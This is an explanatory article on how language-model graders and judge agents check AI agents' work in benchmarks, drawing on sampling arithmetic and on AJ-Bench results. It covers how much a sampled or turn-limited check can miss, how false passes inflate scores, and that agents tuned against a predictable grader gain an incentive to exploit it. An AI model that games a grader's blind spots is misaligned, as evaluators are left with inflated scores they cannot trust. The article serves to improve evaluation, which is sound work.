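# Model-based grading in agent benchmarks: sampled checks, full comparison and what sampling misses

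## How agents' work is graded, and what a sample can detect

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks that an AI system, the agent, carries out with tools over many steps. Each run ends in a score. The agent may have to fix a bug in a program, change an order in a shop's database or gather figures from the web into a spreadsheet. In many benchmarks, a language model then decides whether the work meets the task's requirements. This model grader often inspects only part of the work, because each check costs money and the benchmark's designers limit the number of checks. Auditors, election officials and medical statisticians have long calculated how much a partial inspection can reveal, and their arithmetic applies to agents' work almost unchanged.

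After a run, a grader can examine the trajectory and the final state. The trajectory is the record of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. The final state is the files, records and settings as the agent left them. What the agent says in the trajectory may not match the final state. In an example from Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent ends its run by saying that it has booked a flight, but the run succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database.

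### Programs, people and models as graders

A programmatic check is code that tests an output or a final state by fixed rules. It often compares the work with a reference, which is the correct answer, file or database state. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug reports from open-source Python projects, runs the project's tests on the agent's patch. The patch passes only if it makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the others. Programmatic checks are fast, cost little to run and give the same result every time.

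They also reject correct work that takes an unexpected form. Anthropic reports that its Opus 4.5 model first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research results. One reason was a grader that expected 96.124991… and marked 96.12 as wrong. The score rose to 95% after the testers fixed the grading, clarified ambiguous tasks and gave the model a less restrictive program to work through, so rounding explains only part of the increase.

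Fixed rules work even less well for free text. ROUGE, a long-standing measure for summaries, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference text. El Filali and Bedar (2026) point out in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that a summary with a high ROUGE score can still be inaccurate.

Human graders can read a report for its meaning, and their verdicts serve as the standard for judging other graders, but human graders disagree with one another. El Filali and Bedar consider expert annotation too slow and expensive for evaluation that has to run continuously, and write that in practice experts mostly calibrate the cheaper methods.

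Language models offered a middle ground between the two. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) traces the change to the limits of automatic metrics, which need a target that can be written as a formula or a reference. A language model can instead follow a rubric in plain English, marking each written requirement, or criterion, as met or unmet, and it can grade thousands of outputs quickly. But its verdicts vary from run to run, and El Filali and Bedar warn that the evaluation inherits the judging model's biases and blind spots.

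The first model graders read only the material they were given. You et al. write such a grader as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the work under evaluation, C the material supplied with it, such as a rubric or a reference, and ŷ the verdict. When the work is an agent's run, x and C may omit the state of the world after the run, such as the contents of a file, the rows of a database or the result of executing the code. They may also omit facts the grader does not know, such as the current prescribing information for a drug whose dosage the agent quotes.

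A judge agent is a model grader that can call tools to fetch evidence before it decides. You et al. describe it as a loop. At step t, the judge holds a state that summarizes the case and all findings so far. It chooses an action, such as opening a file, and adds the resulting observation to the next state. The verdict comes from the state at the last step, T. The judge usually decides what to open, and anything it has not opened by step T can affect the verdict only through what the judge infers about it.

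*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a study of confirmation bias in judge agents, includes a set of instructions for one. The judge must list every requirement of the task and match each one to something it has observed, such as a file's contents, test output or database rows. It must rerun the tests itself and treat the agent's own claims ("8 tests passing") as unverified. These instructions are hard to follow when the work is large and the budget is small. Tools also don't improve verdicts everywhere. The gains were uneven when You and colleagues compared five judge agents on three benchmarks where judging was largely a matter of preference.

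In its guide, Anthropic advises grading with programs where possible, models where necessary, and people to validate both. It also suggests letting a model grader answer "Unknown" when it lacks evidence. That option matters when the grader checks only part of an agent's work, because a grader that finds no problem may have missed one in the part it didn't check.

### The chance of missing every bad row

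Suppose an agent delivers a table of N = 10,000 rows, one for each company in a register, with its address and revenue, and d of the rows are wrong. A full comparison would check every row against the source, but this grader makes a sampled check, drawing n different rows at random and comparing only those. Assume for now that it recognises every wrong row it checks.

The number of different samples of n rows is C(N, n), the number of ways to choose n things from N. A sample that misses every bad row consists entirely of good rows, and there are N − d of those to choose from, which makes C(N − d, n) such samples. A random draw makes all samples equally likely, so the chance of missing every bad row is the ratio

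P(miss) = C(N − d, n) / C(N, n) ≈ (1 − d/N)^n.

The first row drawn is good with probability (N − d)/N. If it is, the second is good with probability (N − d − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. Multiplying these probabilities gives the exact chance of a miss. If the sample is small relative to the table, each factor is close to 1 − d/N, which gives the approximation. The approximation slightly overstates the chance of a miss because each good row drawn raises the share of bad rows among those left.

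For the 10,000-row table the formula gives these chances that the grader sees no error at all:

| Rows checked | 1 bad row | 10 bad rows | 100 bad rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.8% | 98% | 82% |
| 100 | 99% | 90% | 36% |
| 300 | 97% | 74% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 35% | under 0.01% |

If one row in a hundred is wrong, a spot check of 20 rows will find no errors about four times out of five. A sample of 300 rows will include at least one of those errors about 95% of the time, but it will nearly always miss a single bad row in a very large table.

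In *Merkle-Tree-Based Verifiable Public Data Auditing for Cloud Object Storage Using Smart Contracts*, Tadi, Gopalachari and colleagues (2026) tested the same formula on stored files. They kept 1,000 objects in a cloud-style store and damaged a known number of them. For each number of damaged objects and each sample size, they drew 2,000 random samples. With 10 damaged objects and samples of 100, 65.1% of the samples contained at least one damaged object, while the formula gives 65.3%. Across all their settings, the two figures differed by at most half a percentage point.

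The size of the collection matters little when the share of bad items stays the same. In their experiment, a sample of 300 from 1,000 objects caught 1% damage 97% of the time. A sample of 300 rows catches 1% bad rows 95% of the time, whether it comes from 10,000 rows or a million. Sampling is attractive because the sample doesn't have to grow with the collection. Tadi and colleagues needed about 0.15 seconds to audit 100 objects whether the store held 1,000 or 10,000, while a full audit of 10,000 took 14.3 seconds, nearly all of it spent fetching the data.

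If the number of bad rows stays fixed while the table grows, a sample of the same size is less likely to include one. A sample of 300 rows has a 3% chance of including a single wrong payment in a table of 10,000, and a 0.03% chance in a table of a million. So whether a sample is large enough depends on how many errors it takes to make the work wrong.

*Checking election outcome accuracy Post-election audit sampling* (Dopp, 2009) examines audits that recount a fixed 3% of the local tallies, the same share as 300 rows out of 10,000. When the winner leads by a wide margin, many tallies would have to be wrong to produce the wrong winner, and a 3% audit would almost certainly include one of them. In a close contest, a few wrong tallies are enough, and in some such contests the audit's chance of catching any is below 10%. A benchmark task that fails on one wrong row is like an extremely close election,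 because a single error can change the result.

### What a clean sample establishes

A grader does not know d. It knows only that it checked n rows and found nothing wrong, and it has to reason backwards. Let p be the share of bad rows. The chance of n clean checks is about (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance equal to 5% gives the largest error rate that a clean sample leaves reasonably open:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

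If n random checks turn up no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from ln(0.05), which is about −2.996, and from the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explained the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations without a death and finding this reassuring. He applied it to published series in which no patient had suffered a vascular injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the series, the results were compatible with a true rate of anywhere from 4 such injuries in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100. The approximation works well above about 30 observations. At n = 20 it gives 15%, while the exact figure is 14%.

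In the example, 300 clean rows put the upper bound at 1%, or about 100 bad rows in the table. With only 20 clean rows, the upper bound is about 1,400 bad rows. The 95% means that if more than 1% of the rows were bad, a sample of 300 would come back clean less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that the table has a 95% chance of being perfect. If the table had a single bad row, the grader would need to check 9,500 of the 10,000 rows to have a 95% chance of finding it.

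Three bad rows in a random sample of 300 suggest about 100 in a table of 10,000. Financial auditors routinely make this kind of projection. *AS 2315*, the audit sampling standard from the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American public companies, gives the example of an auditor who tests 50 items out of 1,000, finds overstatements of $3,000 and projects $60,000 for the whole account. If a task requires a table with no errors, the grader can stop and fail it after finding one bad row, but a clean sample can't prove that the remaining rows are correct.

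Whether the remaining doubt is acceptable depends on the stakes. The PCAOB justifies sampling by weighing the cost and time of examining everything against the harm of a wrong decision. If the uncertainty isn't justified, the only alternative under its standard is to examine all of the data. A developer comparing two early prototypes can accept an error rate somewhere under 1%, but that may be too high for a benchmark that certifies payment files as correct.

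### Four kinds of error outside the formula

A grade can be wrong because the grader never saw the decisive evidence, misread it, or read it correctly but applied the wrong standard. The formula covers only the first case, and only if the grader samples single rows at random from all the relevant data and each bad row can be recognized as bad on its own.

Errors often come in clusters. Suppose the agent saved its table as 100 files of 100 rows, and a script failed on one of them, so that all 100 bad rows are in the same file. A grader that opens three files at random and reads all 300 rows in them misses the bad file 97% of the time. If it instead drew 300 rows at random from all the files, it would miss the errors only 5% of the time. Both graders read 300 rows, but the first makes only three random draws, so the rule of three must be applied to the number of files rather than rows. Election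 researchers found the same effect. As Dopp recounts, an audit needs to examine fewer ballots for the same chance of detection when officials report their counts in smaller batches.

Sampling the output cannot detect missing rows. Suppose the register lists 10,200 companies and the agent left out 200. If the 10,000 delivered rows are all correct, checking any or all of them will find no errors. The PCAOB's standard likewise states that an auditor cannot find items omitted from the accounts by sampling the recorded ones, and must select from a source that includes the omitted items. To look for unrecorded sales, for example, the auditor starts from the shipping documents. For the agent's table, the grader would draw companies from the register and look each one up in the output. The ordinary formula then applies, and 300 look-ups would miss all 200 omissions only about 0.2% of the time.

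This remedy requires an independent list of the items that should be there. Tadi and colleagues deleted objects from their store and detected all 830 deletions, because their system had fixed the names and number of objects in advance. They note that listing the store's contents would not have been enough, because a listing shows only the objects that still exist. When a task asks an agent to find "all" items of some kind, the benchmark's designers may not have such a list, and compiling one can be harder than the task itself.

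Some errors lie in the relation between rows. Two rows may describe the same company under slightly different names, and each looks fine by itself. To notice the duplicate from the sample alone, the grader needs both rows in it. The chance of this for one given pair is

n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1)) = (300 × 299) / (10,000 × 9,999) ≈ 0.0009,

or about 0.09%. Even with 100 separate duplicate pairs in the table, a sample of 300 contains a complete pair less than 9% of the time. For an even chance of holding both members of one given pair, the grader would have to draw about 7,070 rows. It does better to take each sampled row and search the whole table for a twin, because it then needs only one member of the pair in its sample. That raises the chance for a single pair from 0.09% to about 6%. Totals that must agree with their parts raise the same difficulty, as do codes that must match an entry in another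 table. A short program can test many such relations over all the rows at once.

The last kind of error is one that the grader sees but fails to recognise. *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for judge agents, includes a case in which an agent had to repair a bug in VoteNet, a program that detects objects in three-dimensional scans. The agent made an unrelated change. The judge looked at the code but lacked the specialist knowledge to find the real bug, and the agent's edit distracted it.

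Let p be the share of rows that are bad and s the chance that the grader recognises a bad row it checks. Each random check then exposes an error with probability sp instead of p, and the chance that n checks all find nothing is (1 − sp)^n. With 1% bad rows and 300 checks, the chance of missing every error is 5% if the grader recognises every bad row it checks, 22% if it recognises half, and 55% if it recognises a fifth. The rule of three's upper bound on the error rate rises from 3/n to 3/(sn). If the grader recognises half of the errors, 300 clean checks give an upper bound of 2% instead of 1%.

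More coverage, meaning a larger share of the relevant items examined, can only partly solve this problem. A grader with s = 0.5 that reads all 10,000 rows still misses a lone bad row half of the time. Auditors class this as nonsampling risk, which remains even when they examine every item. The formula also overstates the grader's chance of catching repeated errors, because it treats each recognition as independent. If the grader does not know that a certain tax code expired last year, it will accept that code in row 12 and again in row 9,000. For that error s is zero, so reading more rows will not expose it.

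When a study claims that a drug caused no adverse events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask separately how thorough the detection methods were and how many patients the researchers studied, and for how long. A benchmark report that gives only the number of items checked leaves out how thorough the checks were.

### The first rows and the important rows

Judge agents rarely sample at random. They commonly read the beginning of a long file, and when they can choose rows, they may pick those that look important. The guarantee for random sampling doesn't apply in either case, because its derivation assumes that every sample is equally likely.

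A grader that always reads rows 1 to 300 would do as well with those rows as with any others if the bad rows were scattered without any pattern, but errors have causes that produce patterns. A web service may start refusing requests after the thousandth company, or an agent may have tested its script only on the first page of results. In both cases the top of the file has the fewest errors. If all the errors come after row 300, this grader is certain to miss them, and reading the same rows again won't help. Under the PCAOB's standard, a sample must be one that can be expected to represent the whole, so every item must have an opportunity to be selected.

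Choosing the important rows is easier to justify. Under the same standard, auditors should individually examine any item whose error alone could be too large to tolerate. Those items are not part of the sample, so the auditor must still sample the rest to conclude anything about them. Dopp similarly proposes that election candidates be able to add tallies they find suspicious to the randomly chosen ones in a recount. A grader that is good at spotting suspicious rows may well find more errors by choosing them than by sampling at random. But if it finds none, that result can't be used to set an upper bound on errors, because nobody knows how likely the grader was to choose a row that contained one.

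A sample is also weaker if it is predictable. Tadi and colleagues require that a storage provider be unable to foresee which objects the auditor will ask for, since a provider who knew could keep those objects intact and neglect the others. Tuning an agent against a grader that reads only the first page creates a similar incentive, even if nobody intends it. A simple fix is to have a program draw the row numbers at random and give the model those rows to judge.

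### From a call limit to coverage

Benchmark designers limit a judge agent's tool calls or turns, but seldom tell it how many rows to check. A turn is one round of interaction and may include several tool calls. If each call displays 40 rows, a judge limited to 25 calls can see at most 1,000 rows of a 10,000-row table. It would need 250 calls to see them all.

In practice the share will be smaller, because the judge also has to open the task description, find the output file and perhaps consult the source it compares the rows against. If these steps take ten of the 25 calls, 15 remain for reading rows, and coverage falls to 6%. Reading a row is also not enough to check it if the correct value is on a web page that takes another call to open.

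Clustered errors are also a problem when the judge reads rows in blocks of 40. Suppose a table has 250 blocks and the judge uses its 25 calls to read 25 of them, chosen at random. If 100 bad rows are scattered randomly through the table, the judge misses them all less than once in 30,000 attempts. If the same 100 rows are consecutive and fall within three blocks, it misses them all 73% of the time. It misses a single bad row 90% of the time.

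These figures apply to calls that display rows for the model to read. A call that runs a program over the file can check every row against the program's rules, so two judges with the same call limit can differ greatly in coverage. Readers therefore learn little about coverage from a published limit of 25 calls unless they also know what the calls returned.

### What false passes do to a benchmark's score

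A grader gives a false pass when it misses the errors in a piece of work and grades it as correct, and a false fail when it grades correct work as wrong. If it checks only a sample of the work, but flags every error in that sample and nothing else, it can give only false passes, because correct work has no errors to flag. Its mistakes therefore do not cancel out over many runs.

Take 100 runs, of which 60 are correct and 40 are wrong. The grader passes all 60 correct runs, and it also passes 16 of the wrong ones, or 40%. The benchmark reports a score of 76%, when the true figure is 60%. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the general relation:

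p = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0).

In this formula, p is the expected score (no longer the share of bad rows) and θ is the true share of correct runs. The grader's sensitivity, q1, is the share of correct runs it passes, and its specificity, q0, is the share of wrong runs it fails. In the example, p = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76.

The earlier table includes worse values than 40%. If every wrong run contained 100 bad rows and the grader checked 20 rows in each, 82% of the wrong runs would pass and the score would be 93%. Checking 300 rows would lower the score to 62%. If every wrong run contained only one bad row, the score would still be 96% after checking 1,000 random rows per run.

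Researchers who compare a grader's verdicts with human labels usually report one of a few accuracy measures, and the same 100 runs show how these differ. Precision is the share of the grader's positive verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of actual positives that it finds. Both depend on which class counts as positive. If "correct" is the positive class, 60 of the grader's 76 positive verdicts were right, so its precision is 0.79, and it found all 60 correct runs, so its recall is 1. If "wrong" is the positive class, all 24 of its positive verdicts were right, so its precision is 1, but it found only 24 of the 40 wrong runs, so its recall is 0.6.

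F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), and runs from 0 to 1. This grader's F1 is 0.88 for correct runs and 0.75 for wrong ones. A grader that passed every run in this set would also score 0.75 for correct runs. An F1 score therefore means little unless the paper states which class it covers. For work on false passes, the relevant class is wrong runs.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. The grader and the human labels agree on 84 of the 100 runs. Two independent judges with the same pass rates, 76% and 60%, would agree on 0.76 × 0.60 + 0.24 × 0.40 = 55.2% of runs by chance. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, or (0.84 − 0.552)/(1 − 0.552) = 0.64. The grader that passes everything gets a kappa of zero.

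False passes also shrink the reported differences between agents. With the error rates in the example, when an agent improves from 60% to 70% correct, its reported score rises from 76% to 82%, a gain of six points instead of ten. The ratio, 0.6, is Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. If the grader also fails some correct answers, the direction of the bias depends on how accurate the agent is. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the example of a grader that passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of correct ones. This grader overstates a model's true accuracy when it is below 75% and understates it when it is above.

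Anyone who knows the two error rates can undo the distortion by turning the formula round:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1).

For the 100 runs, this gives (0.76 + 0.6 − 1)/0.6 = 0.6, the true figure. The rates have to come from runs that people have labelled, and the labels add uncertainty. In one case that Lee and colleagues compute, with a reported score of 30%, the tester needs about 200 labelled examples to get a confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points, no matter how many more cases the model grades.

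The correction also assumes that the grader makes the same mistakes on every agent's work. This may not hold with sampled checks, which are more likely to miss a few bad rows in a long table than widespread errors. Suppose one agent is right 60% of the time and its failures are glaring, so only 10% of its wrong runs pass. A second agent is right 50% of the time but tends to leave only a few bad rows, so 40% of its wrong runs pass. The first agent scores 64% on the benchmark and the second scores 70%, so the less accurate agent ranks higher.

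Fiedler found such differences in real verdicts. Mistral Large judged two other models' answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Its Youden's J was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other. Correcting both models' biology scores with the same error rates could yield a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model before trusting a corrected comparison. This requires more labelling, which offsets part of the effort saved by using a model grader.

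## AJ-Bench: judge agents with a limit on their turns

The accuracy of a judge agent's verdicts depends on how many turns it gets and what it does with each one. The formulas so far start from a known number of checks, so they can't predict how much accuracy falls when the judge gets fewer turns. *AJ-Bench*, which researchers from the University of Science and Technology of China, the National University of Singapore and the company Meituan released in April 2026, includes an experiment on this. The researchers kept the agents' work fixed, varied the same judge's limit from 1 to 32 turns, and compared its verdicts with labels of success or failure.

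### Recorded work in a restored environment

The benchmark contains 155 tasks and 516 labelled trajectories. Of the trajectories, 183 come from web searches, 229 from work on files and databases, and 104 from office software. The file and database tasks come from MCPMark, a benchmark in which agents reorganise folders or change records in a Postgres database. The office tasks, which require editing PowerPoint, Word and Excel documents, come from OSWorld, where agents operate a desktop computer.

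For files, databases and office documents, the researchers recreate the final state by running the agent's recorded actions in order in a fresh copy of the environment. The judge can then open files, query the database or click through the document. Replaying works only if the same actions always lead to the same result, so the researchers dropped office tasks whose final state changed from one replay to the next.

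Web searches leave no final state to restore. The researchers split each answer into single items, such as one film or one row of a table, and the judge browses the web to check each one separately, so every delivered item gets a verdict. But the judge's instructions are to ignore completeness, so missing items don't count against the agent.

The labels differ in quality. MCPMark's checking scripts produced the labels for file and database tasks, and people then reviewed them. For office tasks, the researchers inspected every trajectory by hand because the original scripts could overlook details. For the 27 trajectories from tasks that require wide tables of web results, the labels come from a majority vote of six language models, so a judge's "error" on these may only be a disagreement with other models.

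### What tools added, and which errors they removed

The researchers ran the same models as judges with and without tools and averaged the results of three runs. Scores are F1 for successful work, multiplied by 100. With tools, gpt-5-mini rose from 59.0 to 72.4 and deepseek-v3.2 from 64.5 to 77.3. The strongest judge without tools, gemini-3-pro-preview, scored 75.1, slightly above gpt-5-mini with tools and below deepseek-v3.2 with tools.

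Tools added 31 points to gpt-5-mini's score on PowerPoint tasks but only 2 on Postgres. In a smaller trial with four more models, tools usually helped, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on file tasks fell from 69.8 to 62.7.

An F1 score for successful work doesn't show which kind of mistake became rarer. The error rates for deepseek-v3.2 do:

| Tasks | False passes, no tools | False passes, tools | False fails, no tools | False fails, tools |
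|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web, wide tables | 44% | 41% | 30% | 17% |
| Web, deep research | 21% | 36% | 49% | 17% |
| Files | 50% | 49% | 30% | 9% |
| Postgres | 70% | 57% | 11% | 6% |
| PowerPoint | 11% | 11% | 54% | 21% |
| Word | 39% | 28% | 25% | 17% |
| Excel | 33% | 19% | 28% | 21% |

On file tasks, nearly all of the improvement came from the judge rejecting correct work less often. It still passed about half of the failed runs, with or without tools. In deep web research, false passes became more common with tools. A likely reason is that a single check can confirm that a required file exists, which settles many doubts about correct work, while finding an error requires the judge to check the right place and recognise the error there.

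The published rates are consistent with the judge passing 35 of 71 failed file runs and 30 of 53 failed Postgres runs. A benchmark that relied on this judge would have reported success rates of 68% for the file runs and 74% for the Postgres runs, when the true rates were 45% and 47%. On the file runs, deepseek-v3.2 had an F1 score of 60 without tools and 73 with them, while a judge that passed every run would have scored 62. With tools, gpt-5-mini passed fewer of the failed runs (38% for files and 35% for Postgres), but it failed more than a quarter of the correct runs on average.

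*AJ-Bench* gives two wrong recall figures for deepseek-v3.2 on Postgres. It reports recall of 60.3% without tools and 72.6% with them, and false-fail rates of 11.4% and 6.4%, but recall and the false-fail rate must add up to 100%. The false-fail rates are the ones to use, because the recalls they imply, 88.7% and 93.6%, are the only values that reproduce the F1 scores in the paper's main results.

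### From one turn to 32

AJ-Bench tested deepseek-v3.2 as a judge on PowerPoint, Word, Excel and file tasks, with a limit of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 turns. F1 rose with the limit in all four groups, and the largest gains came at small limits. Word and PowerPoint tasks gained more from extra turns than Excel and file tasks did.

The paper plots these scores without printing their values. The main experiment gives a sense of their range. With tools, the same model's score rose from 58 to 83 on PowerPoint, 70 to 79 on Word, 70 to 80 on Excel and 60 to 73 on files.

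The judges' procedures help explain why the first few turns matter. An office judge may take only one action per response, and its instructions require at least two evidence-gathering interactions before a verdict, so it can't follow them with a limit of one turn. In a printed log of a file task, the judge first lists the directories it may enter, then displays the folder structure, then opens the agent's output. It doesn't compare anything with a source until the fourth step. A limit of two turns would have ended this inspection before the judge opened the output.

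Later turns add less for the same reason that each further random check does in the sampling formula. The more a judge has examined, the more likely it is to have already found any error present. The judge also uses some later turns to confirm what it established earlier.

The researchers attribute the larger gains on Word and PowerPoint to a greater reliance on gathering information step by step. Office tasks use up turns quickly. In one log, the agent had to move a picture to the right side of slide 2. The judge used six turns to check that picture. It looked at three recorded steps of the agent's work to compare the old and new positions, clicked on the picture twice and clicked on the slide panel once. A judge on a file task can open four files in a single call.

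Office judges may also receive incomplete views. In the main experiment, they read the accessibility tree, a text description of the elements on the screen with their labels and positions. If the tree is too long, the system gives the judge only the first part, with a warning, and the judge must use more turns to read the rest. This also applies to Excel, so it can't explain why Excel gained less than Word and PowerPoint. Excel may have gained less because one view of a spreadsheet shows more of the relevant content than one view of a slide or page.

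A tight turn limit may also bias verdicts towards a pass. The office instructions ask for thorough exploration in general, but they are strictest about failing a run. A judge that has not checked every sheet, page or slide where a missing object could be has no valid ground for a fail. This rule makes sense when the question is whether an object exists, because finding it once proves that it does. But when every paragraph must have a certain format, a pass requires a complete search. In either case, a judge with two turns can't search all of a long document.

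The experiment doesn't show how the turn limit affects false passes, because the researchers report only F1 for each limit. The rise in F1 could come largely from fewer false fails, as it did when they added tools on file tasks. They also don't report what share of the files and pages the judge opened or how many turns it used, and a limit of 32 has no effect if the judge stops after four.

Differences between neighbouring limits are also uncertain. The benchmark has only 24 Word trajectories, so one changed verdict moves accuracy by about four percentage points. In the main experiment, the 95% confidence interval for deepseek-v3.2 with tools on Word ran from 64 to 93. The general rise is more credible than the change between any two neighbouring limits because it appeared in all four groups of tasks.

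The program around the judge can matter as much as its tools. AJ-Bench also tests the judges in ReAct, a procedure where the model writes out its reasoning before each action. On PowerPoint, deepseek-v3.2's score rose from 83 to 95 under ReAct, while gpt-5-mini's fell from 76 to 65. So two benchmarks with the same judge model and turn limit can still differ in how reliably they grade if they run the judge in different programs.

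### More reasoning and more evidence per turn

More turns can raise coverage, while more reasoning should raise the chance that a judge recognises an error in what it has already seen (s in the earlier formula). To test this, the researchers changed both judges' reasoning effort but kept their tools the same. The overall score of gpt-5-mini rose from 72.4 at low effort to 76.0 at medium, then fell to 73.8 at high. The overall score of deepseek-v3.2 was 77.3 without extended reasoning and 77.1 with it.

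Individual scores moved in both directions, which these averages don't show. Extended reasoning raised deepseek-v3.2's score from 80 to 86 on Excel and lowered it from 73 to 69 on files. gpt-5-mini's score on Word fell from 72 at low effort to 64 at high. Some of this is probably noise from small sets, but scores did not rise steadily as they did with more turns. Longer reasoning can't supply the contents of an unopened file, and a model that lacks a fact or misreads the task may reason at length and still make the same mistake.

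Showing the judge more in each turn didn't reliably help either. On Word, gpt-5-mini scored 72 with the accessibility tree, 77 with screenshots and 55 with both. On Excel, both together worked best, at 92. The researchers suspect that combined inputs can distract the judge with noise and repetition. If so, showing a judge more of the evidence can make it worse at recognising errors.

### Errors with the evidence in view

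The researchers sorted the judges' errors into four types. The shares for deepseek-v3.2 without extended reasoning were:

| Tasks | Omitted a necessary tool call | Used the wrong tool | Misread the output | Reasoned wrongly from correct evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web, wide tables | 12% | about 0 | 57% | 31% |
| Web, deep research | 4% | 2% | 40% | 54% |
| Files | 5% | 2% | 56% | 37% |
| Postgres | 6% | 3% | 48% | 42% |
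| PowerPoint | 22% | about 0 | 67% | 11% |
| Word | about 0 | about 0 | 67% | 33% |
| Excel | 20% | about 0 | 60% | 20% |

Misread output and wrong reasoning together made up at least 73% of the judge's errors in every group, with or without extended reasoning. With extended reasoning, the highest share of errors from omitted calls was 27%, on Postgres. This suggests that a higher turn limit would not fix most of the remaining errors, because the judge had already obtained the material it needed.

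The office percentages are based on very few cases. The PowerPoint shares, for example, exactly match two, six and one out of nine errors. The file and Postgres shares are consistent with totals of 41 and 33 errors, so they are more informative.

A judge can misread the evidence even when it has seen all of it. In the VoteNet case described earlier, the judge had read the entire program file, including the faulty line, which set a layer to expect 256 input channels instead of 512, but it never checked that number. On web tasks, misreading may also occur because the judge sees long pages only as summaries written by the same model, and a summary can omit the decisive detail.

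The classification may also understate how often judges open only some of the necessary files. An error caused by skipping a file belongs under omitted calls, but whoever sorts the errors can put it there only if they know which unopened file contained the problem. The researchers don't explain how they handled such cases.

### Logs of a lost verdict, a wrong rule and a partial check

In one file task, an agent had to find a particular mathematics paper and rename it answer.html. It read 51 papers but renamed none. The judge searched for answer.html, found it did not exist and wrote that the agent had not created the required file. The judge's run ended after four turns and 608 tokens of output, but the system recorded a pass.

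*AJ-Bench* offers two possible explanations for the false pass. The judge may have run out of tokens before giving its final verdict, or the program that extracts verdicts may have picked up an earlier, incorrect output. The researchers classify the case as one of omitted tool calls but note that it could be a system fault. However, the judge had made the one tool call it needed and drawn the right conclusion from it, so reading more papers wouldn't have helped. If the judge did run out of tokens, the program could have prevented the false pass by recording "no verdict" when it found no clear final answer.

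In another case, the judge examined everything but applied the wrong standard. The agent had to find all files with duplicate content and move them to a folder called duplicates, but it moved only one file from each pair. The judge read every file and computed its hash, a short code that is the same for files with identical contents. It confirmed seven pairs of duplicates and saw that one file from each pair was still in the original folder.

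The judge then considered a strict reading of the task, in which both files in each pair had to move, and a lenient one, in which the agent could keep one copy in place. It noted the reasoning behind the strict rule, that a file with duplicate content is not unique, but called the agent's reading "defensible and consistent" and passed the run. MCPMark's script requires that no member of any pair remain in the original folder. The task did say "all files with duplicate content", though many people would tidy a folder the way the agent did. The judge already had every relevant fact, so only a clearer rule could have changed its verdict.

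The remaining log comes closest to a sampled check. An agent had to read all the files in a folder, extract every date in 2024 and write the dates to timeline.txt in order, each with the path of its source. The agent could list a false date or overlook a real one.

After opening timeline.txt, the judge said it would check "a few key files" and opened three, the sources of the timeline's first three entries. It found 2024 dates in them. To check the order, it looked at the first three entries and the last one.

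In step 21, the judge checked for possible omissions. It wrote that it would scan "all text files" for dates, then opened four files, none of which contained a 2024 date. It passed the run with high confidence, giving as one reason that "all 2024 date information from all files was extracted".

In the printed steps, the judge opens seven source files, which is too few to support that sentence unless the folder was very small. But the log omits steps 6 to 20, and the judge may have read the rest of the folder in them. The paper also doesn't give the true label for this run. The log therefore doesn't show whether the judge missed an error, or even whether its coverage was low. With a complete log, a short program could check coverage by comparing the files the judge opened with the full list of files in the folder.

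### Other tests of a judge's budget

Few other experiments change a judge's budget while keeping the work being judged the same. The closest is in *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which tested a judge agent on OSReward, a set of 1,019 human-labeled recordings of agents using computers and phones. By default, the judge inspects each recording in up to three separate passes. In each pass, it makes up to four tool calls to look for evidence that the agent succeeded and at least four more to look for evidence that it failed.

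When the researchers restricted this exploration, accuracy fell from 87.2% to 86.4% on the full set and from 70.4% to 68.7% on a subset of 284 hard cases. That is a net loss of about eight correct verdicts in the full set and five in the hard subset. The paper doesn't state how tight the restriction was, so we can't tell from these figures how much accuracy changes with a given number of calls.

The loss is small partly because the judge has a fallback. Before it explores, the same model gives an initial verdict from the last five screenshots and the record of the agent's actions, and this verdict counts if exploration is inconclusive. On the full set, a similar judge that looked only once reached 87.0%, so limiting exploration could remove only a small gain.

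On the hard cases, the single look reached only 57.0%. Full exploration added 13 points, and restricted exploration kept about 12 of them, which fits the large early gains in *AJ-Bench*. But part of the gain from full exploration reflects the mix of good and bad runs. Balanced accuracy, which weights successful and failed runs equally, rose by only three points, from 65.2% to 68.3%.

Sun and colleagues also varied the budget of OS-Themis, a judge that checks intermediate milestones against selected screenshots. Its mean balanced accuracy rose from 74.2% with four milestones and eight screenshots to 75.9% with six milestones and 12 screenshots.

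Designers can also use a larger budget to grade the same run several times. In *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), a judge agent verifies a run an odd number of times, without altering the key evidence, and the majority verdict is final. Accuracy against human labels rose with the number of verifications. Repetition helps when the judge examines the evidence differently on each attempt, but a vote can't correct a mistake that the judge makes on most attempts.

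*Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (2026) tests coverage more directly, because it controls the evidence rather than the number of calls. Its researchers hid about 25%, 50% or 75% of the eligible evidence in a selected part of each fixed run. On one benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate of verification failure rose from 24.3% with a quarter of the evidence hidden to 31.4% with three quarters hidden. The judge could not choose what to look at, so the experiment does not show how well judges choose what to check when their calls are limited.

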